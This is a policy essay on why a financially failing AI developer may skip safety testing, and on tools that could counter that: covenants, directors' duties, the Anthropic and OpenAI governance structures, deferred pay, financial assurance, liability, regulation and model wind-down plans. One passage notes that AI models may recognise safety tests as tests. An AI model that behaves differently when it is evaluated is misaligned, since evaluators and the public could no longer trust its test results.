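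Managers could put off the sale by paying suppliers late, drawing on a credit line or counting revenue they only hope for. This would be harder if an outside accountant subtracted unpaid bills and borrowed money from the bank balance. The founders could also threaten to leave, which would frighten off most buyers. Still, an agreed sale is probably the most useful of the four tools because it gives the owners less reason to gamble, while the other three are mostly ways to police a company that still has that incentive.

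### When lenders take control

Lenders gain real power when a company breaches a loan covenant, but some evidence about what happens next is discouraging. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) studied 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017 whose loans set a minimum for net worth, or for short-term assets relative to short-term debts. Companies just above the minimum are usually much like those just below it, except that lenders to the companies below it have gained new rights, so comparing the two groups comes close to isolating the lenders' influence.

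Over the four quarters after a breach, companies had 22% more workplace safety violations than would otherwise be expected. In a comparison limited to companies within 20% of the minimum, the increase was 25%. Violations were rare to begin with, so this is roughly one extra violation a year for every 14 companies.

Chatterjee and colleagues call these violations "accidents", but the records come from government enforcement actions, some of which begin with a worker's complaint. Workers may complain more during layoffs, which could raise the number of recorded violations even if safety hasn't changed. That explanation is less likely because injury rates from a separate government survey also rose after breaches.

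The estimate that penalties rose by 83% is harder to trust, because the underlying figure, 0.144 on a logarithmic scale, would normally mean an increase of about 15%, and because most companies had no penalty.

Violations clearly rose at companies without a credit rating. It was unclear whether they rose at companies with a rating or where unions were strong. Chatterjee and colleagues take the union result as a sign that unions protect workers, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference in either comparison.

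Lenders wanted their money back, and companies cut costs to reassure them. The lenders probably did not ask for more dangerous workplaces. Chatterjee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that employment fell by 10% in the year after a breach. The remaining employees then have more work, and safety training has to be funded from a smaller budget.

A lender's dislike of financial risk therefore does not reliably protect the public. The lender in the table objects to the gamble largely because it uses up cash that could repay the loan. But a gamble may consist only of skipping tests, and the lender would then still recover $1.6 billion after an ordinary failure. If the chance of disaster were 1% instead of 5%, skipping the tests would raise the lender's average repayment from $1.64 billion to $1.70 billion, at an expected cost to other people of $2 billion. A lender concerned only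 with repayment would approve, yet might well forbid an expensive research project that could hurt nobody.

Investors who want a covenant to protect the public should choose carefully what happens after a breach. A right to early repayment puts the company under more financial pressure. It would be safer to delay the release or appoint an independent monitor whose fee does not depend on whether the company recovers.

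### What directors owe

Directors can refuse a gamble that investors want, but the law seldom requires them to. Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors serve the company for the benefit of its shareholders. In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this remains true when a company is close to insolvency. Once the company is insolvent, creditors may sue the directors on its behalf, but they cannot sue for breach of duty on their own behalf.

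Directors still have a lot of freedom when a company is insolvent. In *Quadrant* (2015), Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that they may keep the company going in the honest hope of a recovery, even if the creditors end up losing more. The creditor in that case had complained that directors moved an allegedly insolvent company into riskier investments to benefit its owner, which is almost exactly gambling for resurrection. The court had dismissed that part of the complaint in 2014, treating the decision as a matter of business judgment.

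British law makes directors consider creditors' interests sooner. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that this duty begins when a company is insolvent or nearly so, or when an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Directors must give creditors' interests more weight as the company's prospects get worse. They may also have to pay personally if they keep trading after they should have realised the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding an insolvent liquidation or administration.

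*Sequana* is relevant to AI because it involved harm to outsiders. A company with an uncertain bill for cleaning up a polluted American river paid its parent a dividend of €135 million and entered insolvent administration almost ten years later. The Supreme Court decided that the duty to consider creditors had not yet arisen when the company paid the dividend, because insolvency was then only a risk. But lower courts found that the dividend broke a separate law against putting assets beyond creditors' reach.

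People a company has already harmed may count as creditors, so these rules can help them. People its next model might harm have no claim yet, and neither Delaware nor Britain requires directors to consider them as insolvency approaches. Protecting existing creditors could even give directors a reason to rush a release, if that offers the best chance of repayment.

Delaware law requires directors to make an honest effort to monitor the most important safety risks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. But any damages in such a case go to the company, and directors who monitor a lawful risk carefully may still decide to take it.

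A public benefit corporation gives directors more freedom to refuse a gamble on safety, because shareholders would struggle to punish them for refusing. But as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges, this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public purpose, and at a listed Delaware company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A campaign group could perhaps afford that. However, judges accept almost any informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person might make, so they would probably also protect directors who approved a gamble because they thought the company's survival would benefit humanity.

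### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it did not think the legal form was enough. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust's five trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly because they act through the directors they elect. To stop a release that managers wanted, they would need the support of a majority of the seven-member board.

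Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of the shareholder votes. The Tech Portal counts the seventh director as the trust's too, but the trust only nominates that person and needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The founders will probably control the committee. One of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, will sit on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

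If the trust's three directors wanted to hold back a model and the other three wanted to release it, a director acceptable to the founders would cast the deciding vote. The trust could replace its three directors, but that would not give it a fourth vote. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

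Anthropic's seven founders have a great deal of power when they agree. A majority of them decides how to vote their special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

This weakness existed before the listing. The trust's own lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the old charter also required approval from at least 75% of the board. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The listing seems to have moved much of the power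 over the trust from outside investors to people who work at Anthropic.

That may protect the trust in good times, because many founders and employees joined for the mission. Thezvi noted that the employees' special votes also depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity. In a cash crisis, however, the founders and employees would lose their jobs and shares. If a rescuer offered money on the condition that the trust be weakened, they might accept, since the trustees would have no money to offer instead.

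Bankruptcy would weaken the trust further. Creditors and a judge would have a large say in what happened to Anthropic's models, and a company that bought them would not need to have a trust. The Standard describes a provision that would hold Anthropic's directors to the company's public purpose even if an outsider obtained the trust's share, but this would not help if the models went to another company.

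On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may mean it, but the trust could not easily hold him to the promise if the founders and employees disagreed.

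### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct veto, as it can halt a model's release. The committee is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, a commitment Delaware's attorney general secured before allowing the restructuring.

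The veto looks stronger than anything Anthropic's trust has, but it is less independent. When the new structure began, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, with Kolter the main exception. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation's directors would have to discipline a board made up largely of themselves.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's survival. It received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, which is meant to pay for its charitable work. If OpenAI were about to fail, a veto could cost the Foundation nearly everything it owned. The committee could still legally stop the release, but its members might be reluctant to do so. If OpenAI went bankrupt anyway, creditors could sell the technology to a buyer the committee had no power over.

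A board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The dispute was not clearly about safety, and OpenAI had plenty of money. Directors at a failing company could face the same threat of mass resignation with only weeks of cash left.

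### Paying executives to take fewer risks

A board can also change what executives stand to gain. Share options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, can reward executives for plans that lose shareholders money on average. For example, a chief executive might have options to buy shares at $100, the current price. A safe plan keeps the price at $100, so the options pay nothing. A risky plan takes the price to either $180 or zero, with equal chances. The shares are then worth only $90 on average, but each option is worth $40 on average, because it pays $80 half the time.

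The problem gets worse when a company is in trouble. If the shares have fallen to $20, only a large recovery will make the options worth anything. This fits Akey and Appel's finding that the rise in pollution occurred mainly at companies whose executives gained from a more volatile share price.

Executives who own shares outright lose money when the price falls. Anthropic's founders each hold between 241 million and 245 million shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, each holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but that would still leave each with roughly $4 billion. They must keep most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so they would share in the loss if a disaster happened in that time. They therefore have good reason to be careful now, but would have much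 less if the shares became almost worthless.

Deferred pay, which executives receive years after earning it, can make them more cautious. Sundaram and Yermack (2007) found in *Pay Me Later* that chief executives with large pensions and other deferred pay ran their companies more conservatively. Like lenders, these executives might not receive what they were owed if the company became insolvent, so they had a reason to avoid bankruptcy, but not necessarily to protect the public.

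Clawbacks let a company take back pay it has already awarded. Most of the evidence on them concerns accounting. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that managers at companies that adopted clawbacks manipulated their accounts less, but did more to reach profit targets by other means, such as cutting research. This is worrying for safety because testing is also easy to cut. American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover executives' pay after a serious accounting error, but not after a safety disaster.

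Qun Harris, Misa Tanaka and colleagues tested the effect on risk more directly in a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England. Participants took less risk when they could lose their bonuses. But the effect weakened or disappeared when they had to reach a high target or outperform others to earn any bonus. Executives of a lagging AI developer are under both kinds of pressure.

Deferred pay can deter a gamble by a failing company only if it keeps its value after the company fails. An executive who owns 0.1% of the developer in the example would gain $1.85 million on average from the gamble. If an outside trustee held $40 million of that executive's pay in cash, to be forfeited only if there was a disaster, the gamble would cost the executive $2 million on average. A company short of cash could not set aside that much, so the board would have to do it while the company was prosperous. For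 a founder with a much larger stake, the sum needed would quickly become impractical.

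## What regulators can do before a developer fails

Some of a failing developer's investors and directors would profit from its gamble on safety, so outsiders may have to stop it. Regulators usually punish companies with fines, and courts make them pay damages, but both deter a company less as it runs out of money.

The healthy company in the earlier example gained about $6 million on average by taking a 2% risk of disaster, so a slightly larger fine for cutting safeguards would deter it. The failing company gains $1.85 billion. If the fine is due after the launch, the company pays only if it survives, which happens 28.5% of the time, so the fine would have to be about $6.5 billion. If regulators caught the company only half the time, no fine would be large enough. Even a fine that took the whole company would leave the gamble worth $1.4 billion to the owners, compared with $1 billion for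 the safe course.

Regulators could demand immediate payment of a fine, but that would take cash the company needs to stay in business, and few officials want the blame for a bankruptcy. If the company does go bankrupt, the fine may also reduce what is left for victims and other creditors.

### What current laws ask about money

Today's laws on frontier AI rely on fines, and they treat a developer's finances mainly as a measure of its size. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, with fines capped at $1 million per violation. A laggard whose revenue fell below $500 million would escape the requirement even if its model were still dangerous. Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

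New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Its new oversight office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already checks whether banks and insurers are solvent. The office could probably learn to check the solvency of AI developers too, but the Act does not require this.

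The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine for a company with few sales is therefore only €15 million. The Act also requires member states to consider the economic viability of small companies when they set other penalties. It requires the private bodies that certify some AI systems, but not the developers, to carry liability insurance.

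None of these three laws requires a developer to show that it could pay for a disaster or keep its safeguards running through a financial crisis. News reports of the White House Accord described promises about internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no financial test. The Accord is voluntary, so a desperate company could abandon it. As Gan noted, it also sets no limit on speed.

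The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, could make the problem slightly worse. It would base a developer's audits and assessments on its revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would spare small companies an expensive process, but if lower revenue meant lighter audits, a developer would face less scrutiny as it approached failure.

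### Insurance before drilling

Financial assurance is a bond, insurance policy or deposit that a firm must hold in advance to cover harm it may cause. The firm pays while it still has money, which avoids the main weakness of a fine, that a failing firm may be unable to pay it. The best evidence that this works comes from Texas, where small oil and gas companies could drill, pollute and go bankrupt before anyone made them clean up.

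In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to hold a bond or similar cover. Insurers based the price on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Drillers had to comply at their next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had already assigned the renewal months, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare drillers that needed a bond with similar drillers that did not need one yet.

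Four-fifths of these businesses had annual revenue below about $1 million, while the largest had more than $2 billion. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* contains these figures and most of the results below.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of drillers leaving the industry | 28.3% in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before |
| Largest fifth leaving the industry | 7.1%, compared with 7.0% the year before |
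| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% | About 5% lower once a driller needed a bond |
| Wells abandoned by departing drillers | About 3 a month, down from 16 |
| Violations of water-protection rules | About 25% lower overall, and 33% lower among the smallest 80% |
| Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled | 69% lower per active drilling rig |

Much of the small drillers' production continued under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of drillers, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9% in the years before and after. Their most productive leases were more than three times as likely as usual to change hands. The drillers with the worst environmental records left altogether, and larger, cleaner companies took over most of the output. Boomhower concluded that some of the production that stopped may have cost society more than it was worth.

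A fall in oil prices or a national change in safety practices could have produced similar results, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which made no such change. The extra departures and the drop in abandoned wells were about as large in that comparison. The fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51%. It is also the hardest result to attribute to the bonds, because the records did not reliably show which company was responsible.

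Boomhower therefore had good reason to call financial assurance an important tool in dangerous industries, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. But the Texas bonds were small. A driller could cover 50 wells with a $50,000 bond, while plugging and cleaning up one abandoned well typically cost $20,000 to $40,000, the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reported. The bonds probably worked partly because an insurer had to assess each driller and could refuse the worst.

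Small bonds let owners avoid cleanup costs. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* described how large companies sell ageing wells to smaller and smaller ones, until the last owner goes bankrupt and leaves the government to pay. In theory, cleanup duties survive bankruptcy, and IEEFA, an energy research institute, stressed that they have high priority in American bankruptcies. But one expert said in DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms* that a government may be "first in line when there is nothing there". Another expert in the same article said that states have the most bargaining power before they grant a permit. For an AI developer, the equivalent moment would be before it trains a dangerous model, when investors have just given it money.

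### Insuring the $10 billion company

Suppose the failing developer in the worked example must insure itself against harm to others. A fair premium equals the expected payout, which is 5% of the cover for a company that gambles. At $37 billion of cover, the premium cancels the owners' $1.85 billion gain. The developer doesn't need cover for the full $200 billion of harm, because the premium only has to match that gain.

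Insurance gives the owners a reason to test their model only if the insurer can tell when tests are missing and charge a higher premium. If the insurer notices missing tests a quarter of the time, the cover has to be four times as large as if it always noticed, or $148 billion. If the company lied to the insurer, it would be better to make the insurer pay the victims first and then recover what it can from the company, because letting the insurer refuse to pay would leave the victims with nothing.

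Insurers are unlikely to offer $37 billion of cover, since Trout put the commercial limit for one company at roughly $20 billion. But even $20 billion would reduce the owners' gain from $1.85 billion to $850 million. The company would also have to find a $1 billion premium before it could gamble. A company with $300 million left couldn't pay that without new investors, who would also have to examine the risk.

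Insurers also know much less about AI disasters than about oil wells. Texas had thousands of drillers with years of accidents and violations on record. An AI insurer would have to estimate the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened, judging a few companies by tests that their models may recognise as tests. It might charge too little and encourage companies to gamble on safety, or charge so much that careful companies could not operate. A government could insure losses above $20 billion, but political pressure might keep its premiums low.

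Small companies would struggle most with the cost of cover. The Star-Telegram reported that oil and gas groups argued tougher Texas rules would put too much pressure on small producers, although an advocacy group's study had found that small producers were more likely to cause environmental incidents. In AI, regulators could base the amount of cover on what a model can do. A start-up with a harmless chatbot would then need little, while one selling an unfiltered model that could help someone make a weapon would need much more. The requirement would still push some second-tier developers out, and in Polborn's race model, the remaining companies may take more risk when only two are left.

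### Changing who pays after a disaster

Liability could also deter developers before a disaster happens. Weil proposed punitive damages for near misses. If a developer's carelessness did a little harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well as the actual damage.

Suppose the gamble has a 5% chance of causing the $200 billion disaster, a 20% chance of a near miss with $10 million of damage, and a 75% chance of neither. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 billion. To make the developer pay for that harm through near misses, the court would have to award $50 billion for each one.

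The threat of bankruptcy after a near miss would deter a healthy company. The healthy company that gained $6 million from a gamble with a 2% risk of disaster would lose almost $2 billion on average if the gamble also had a 20% chance of a near miss that bankrupted it. The failing company would still gamble, because even if a near miss always bankrupted it, the gamble would be worth $2.25 billion to its owners, more than twice the value of the safe course. Weil therefore wanted developers to carry insurance as well.

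American courts would probably not allow such an award today. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of more than nine times the actual damage are rarely constitutional, which would limit the award in this example to about $90 million. Courts would also have to estimate how close a near miss came to catastrophe, and developers would have a new reason to hide near misses.

Another reform would make the other developers pay for damages that the developer who caused them cannot cover. If five companies shared this liability and one caused $200 billion of harm, each of the other four would owe $50 billion. A 5% risk of that harm has an expected cost of $2.5 billion for each of them, or $10 billion in total. They would have a strong reason to watch a failing rival, and they could afford to buy it out, because its owners gain only $1.85 billion by gambling.

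But the failing company's owners could exploit their rivals' fear by threatening to release an untested model unless the rivals paid for it, which would force careful companies to pay for a reckless one. Leading developers might also use their new interest in safety as an excuse to keep smaller competitors out.

The United States already has a version of shared liability for nuclear power. Operators must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences against victims' claims. In return, the law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage. Trout argued for a similar combination of limited strict liability and compulsory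 insurance for AI.

The cap changes little for a failing developer, which could not have paid more anyway, and the compulsory insurance is an improvement. But a $16 billion cap would remove most of Google's liability for a $200 billion disaster. The nuclear pool also spreads the cost across more than 90 reactors, while an AI pool might have only five companies. Nuclear operators must also be licensed and regularly inspected, so the nuclear example does not show that liability works alone.

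Amodei wants to keep the existing liability rules, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. In the passage that thezvi quoted, he opposed any weakening of liability and said that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also thought liability could not ensure safety by itself. Thezvi agreed on both points. But keeping the existing rules does not help victims collect from a company that has no money, which is one reason to control dangerous models directly.

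### Controls that do not depend on money

A regulator with the power to forbid a release can use it even if the company couldn't pay fines or damages. There is good evidence from other workplaces that inspections improve safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied random safety inspections in California and found that inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar uninspected ones, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspecting AI models would be harder, because inspectors can't identify a model's dangers as confidently as they can spot a missing machine guard.

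Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed five principles for federal law, which HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) listed:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
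- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block release, internal use or training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.
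- An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of ability. It could block a model that did not meet them, even if the model posed no immediate danger.

These rules would cover gambles the public cannot see, because a laggard that used a new model for its own research would have to assess that use while outsiders watched. The waiting period would remove most of the benefit of such a gamble, since a company with two months of cash would run out of money before the wait ended. The company could still sell the model during the wait, so it would not lose that income.

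The evaluators might not have enough power. In September, Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert, objected that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, change its managers or close, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. CNBC reported her comments, which 凤凰网 relayed in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Amodei's November proposal would give the government power to block a model, which partly addresses her objection.

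Evaluators may also lack the access they need. Thezvi wrote that companies had not given their first evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that risk reports would restrain a company determined to write misleading ones. A developer months from failure would have an especially strong reason to mislead.

Some critics think the proposals would slow AI too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and that Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. The result matters more for the overall pace of AI than for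 a failing company, which may not have four months left.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports a more basic objection from two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could amount to "safety-washing". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently instead. A ban would make it unnecessary to judge each model, but companies would still have the models they already sell, and a desperate company could misuse them.

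Other critics distrust Amodei's motives. HotAir argued that the evaluators have such close ties to Anthropic that the company would end up regulating its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had asked in September whether the industry should police itself at all when the man proposing the rules ran the leading company. Public agencies could avoid much of this conflict of interest by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves.

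Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics some support. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws. The bill would also have let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. The Frontier Act has a similar limit, although Amodei's principles would allow earlier action. A regulator who has to prove imminent danger may struggle to stop a company that has skipped the tests that would reveal the danger.

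HotAir also relayed a complaint that Anthropic's draft legislation would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 1% of what the largest models now use. This threshold could burden smaller companies, but it would also cover second-tier developers that a threshold set only for the newest frontier models would miss. Some of those developers are probably closer to failure than the leaders are.

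American rules would not bind Chinese developers, and HotAir noted that one Chinese model was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei answered that the United States has other ways to slow China, including limits on chip exports. If he is wrong, American companies would lose customers to foreign rivals, and strict rules could push a weak developer towards failure. President Trump went further in September, predicting that tough regulation would drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

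Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Still, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Even a strong law would depend on officials willing to use it. Blocking a model delays a prosperous company's profits but may put a failing one out of business, so thousands of employees and investors would ask the regulator to make an exception. During the American savings and loan crisis, regulators often gave in to such pressure and let insolvent lenders stay open, which left the lenders more time to gamble.

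### Noticing trouble early

Regulators of other industries check a company's finances before the company can endanger the public. In the European Union, a new airline must show that it can meet its obligations for two years and pay three months of costs without income. Authorities can suspend its licence if they doubt it can meet its obligations over the next 12 months. In the United States, new airlines also need enough money to cover three months of costs, and federal safety inspectors have guidance on watching airlines in financial trouble more closely.

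Closer inspection would be a good way to regulate AI developers because it adds safeguards without taking the company's money. Rose's and Dionne's findings on airline accidents give inspectors some reason to watch distressed companies. But Madsen's finding on profit goals suggests that inspectors who looked only at the companies closest to bankruptcy might miss others that were cutting corners on safety to reach a target.

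Bank regulation offers a model for acting before a developer fails. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to intervene as a bank loses capital, the cushion that protects depositors from its losses. They must first restrict what the bank does. When its capital falls to 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to take it over or explain why another course would be better. This reduces regulators' temptation to wait, and ideally takes control from the owners while they still have something to lose.

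An AI regulator could base its restrictions on how many months of cash a developer has left. At 12 months, the developer would have to share its cash forecasts and update a plan for closing safely. At six months, it would need approval before releasing a model or using a new one for research. At three months, an administrator would take charge of its most dangerous models. The regulator would need to adjust these thresholds for companies with reliable income or contracts they could cancel.

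Developers would try to stay above each limit. They could delay paying suppliers, move debts to other companies or rush out a product to bring in cash. Rushing out a product is the most worrying response, because a rule meant to stop a gamble could cause one just before it took effect. Requiring approval for releases while a developer is still well above the first limit would help, but it would put more healthy companies under supervision.

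News that a developer had crossed a financial limit could frighten away customers, staff and lenders, so regulators would have to keep the warning confidential. That would be difficult for listed companies, which must tell investors about serious threats to their business. Financial warnings can also come too late. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within two days of announcing a large loss, even though its official capital ratios had looked healthy. A developer could fail almost as quickly if investors withdrew from a funding round it was counting on.

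### Who looks after the models

A bankrupt developer's most valuable asset may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A court-supervised sale normally aims to raise as much as possible for creditors, and the highest bidder might want the model without its safety filters. The developer may also owe money to the cloud company that stores the weights. If it stops paying, protection of the model and monitoring of its users could end within days.

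American law gives the public some protection. In *Midlantic* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic waste in violation of laws that protected public health. A court might treat dangerous model weights the same way, but only if a law already said how companies must protect them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews some foreign purchases for national security risks, could also block certain buyers. Neither protection would require an American buyer to keep the model's safety filters.

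A wind-down plan could settle these questions in advance. It would name a custodian to hold the weights, list the safeguards a buyer must keep, and specify when to delete the model if no suitable buyer wants it. The custodian would need to control every copy, including those held by cloud companies. Deletion would upset creditors who hoped to sell the model, so lenders would have to accept the plan when they made the loan.

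User data needs separate rules. If a company's privacy policy forbids selling personal information, an American bankruptcy court can appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale, but the judge may still allow it. A plan could instead require the company to delete conversations unless users agree to transfer them. This would protect users more firmly than in Character.AI's sale, where state attorneys general had to ask for such protection.

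The safety staff may be hardest to keep, since rivals will offer them jobs as soon as they hear of the trouble. If 100 safety and security workers each earn $500,000 a year, keeping them for six months costs $25 million. A prosperous developer could easily leave that sum with an outside trustee, along with money for computing power. The money would let the staff maintain the filters and protect the weights until a buyer or the custodian took over. An untested plan would be worth little, so regulators should run a drill in which the company hands over a model.

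### Rescue money

A government could also save a failing developer with loans or a takeover fund, especially if hospitals or the military depended on its models. The effect on safety would depend on who received the money and when.

If the owners in the worked example expected a rescue worth $5 billion to them after an ordinary failure, their gain from gambling would fall from $1.85 billion to about $680 million, because they would lose the rescue if they caused a disaster. If they expected the same rescue even after a disaster, the gain would fall only to about $930 million. So a promise of rescue makes the final gamble less attractive either way, and more so if the government refuses to help owners who cause a disaster. The government may find it hard to refuse if the company's services are essential.

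The larger danger comes years before a rescue, when a developer that expects one can sign bigger computing contracts and take on more debt. Lenders will charge it less because they expect the government to repay them. Owners keep the profits if the expansion succeeds, and taxpayers cover part of the loss if it fails. The rescue would also keep another competitor in the race, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an additional competitor can raise the overall risk.

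A government can avoid rewarding the owners by wiping out their shares and paying only to protect the models and users. But owners who expect to receive nothing have the same incentive as in the original example, with $1.85 billion to gain from gambling before the rescue. So the regulator would have to take away their power to release models before telling them they would lose the company.
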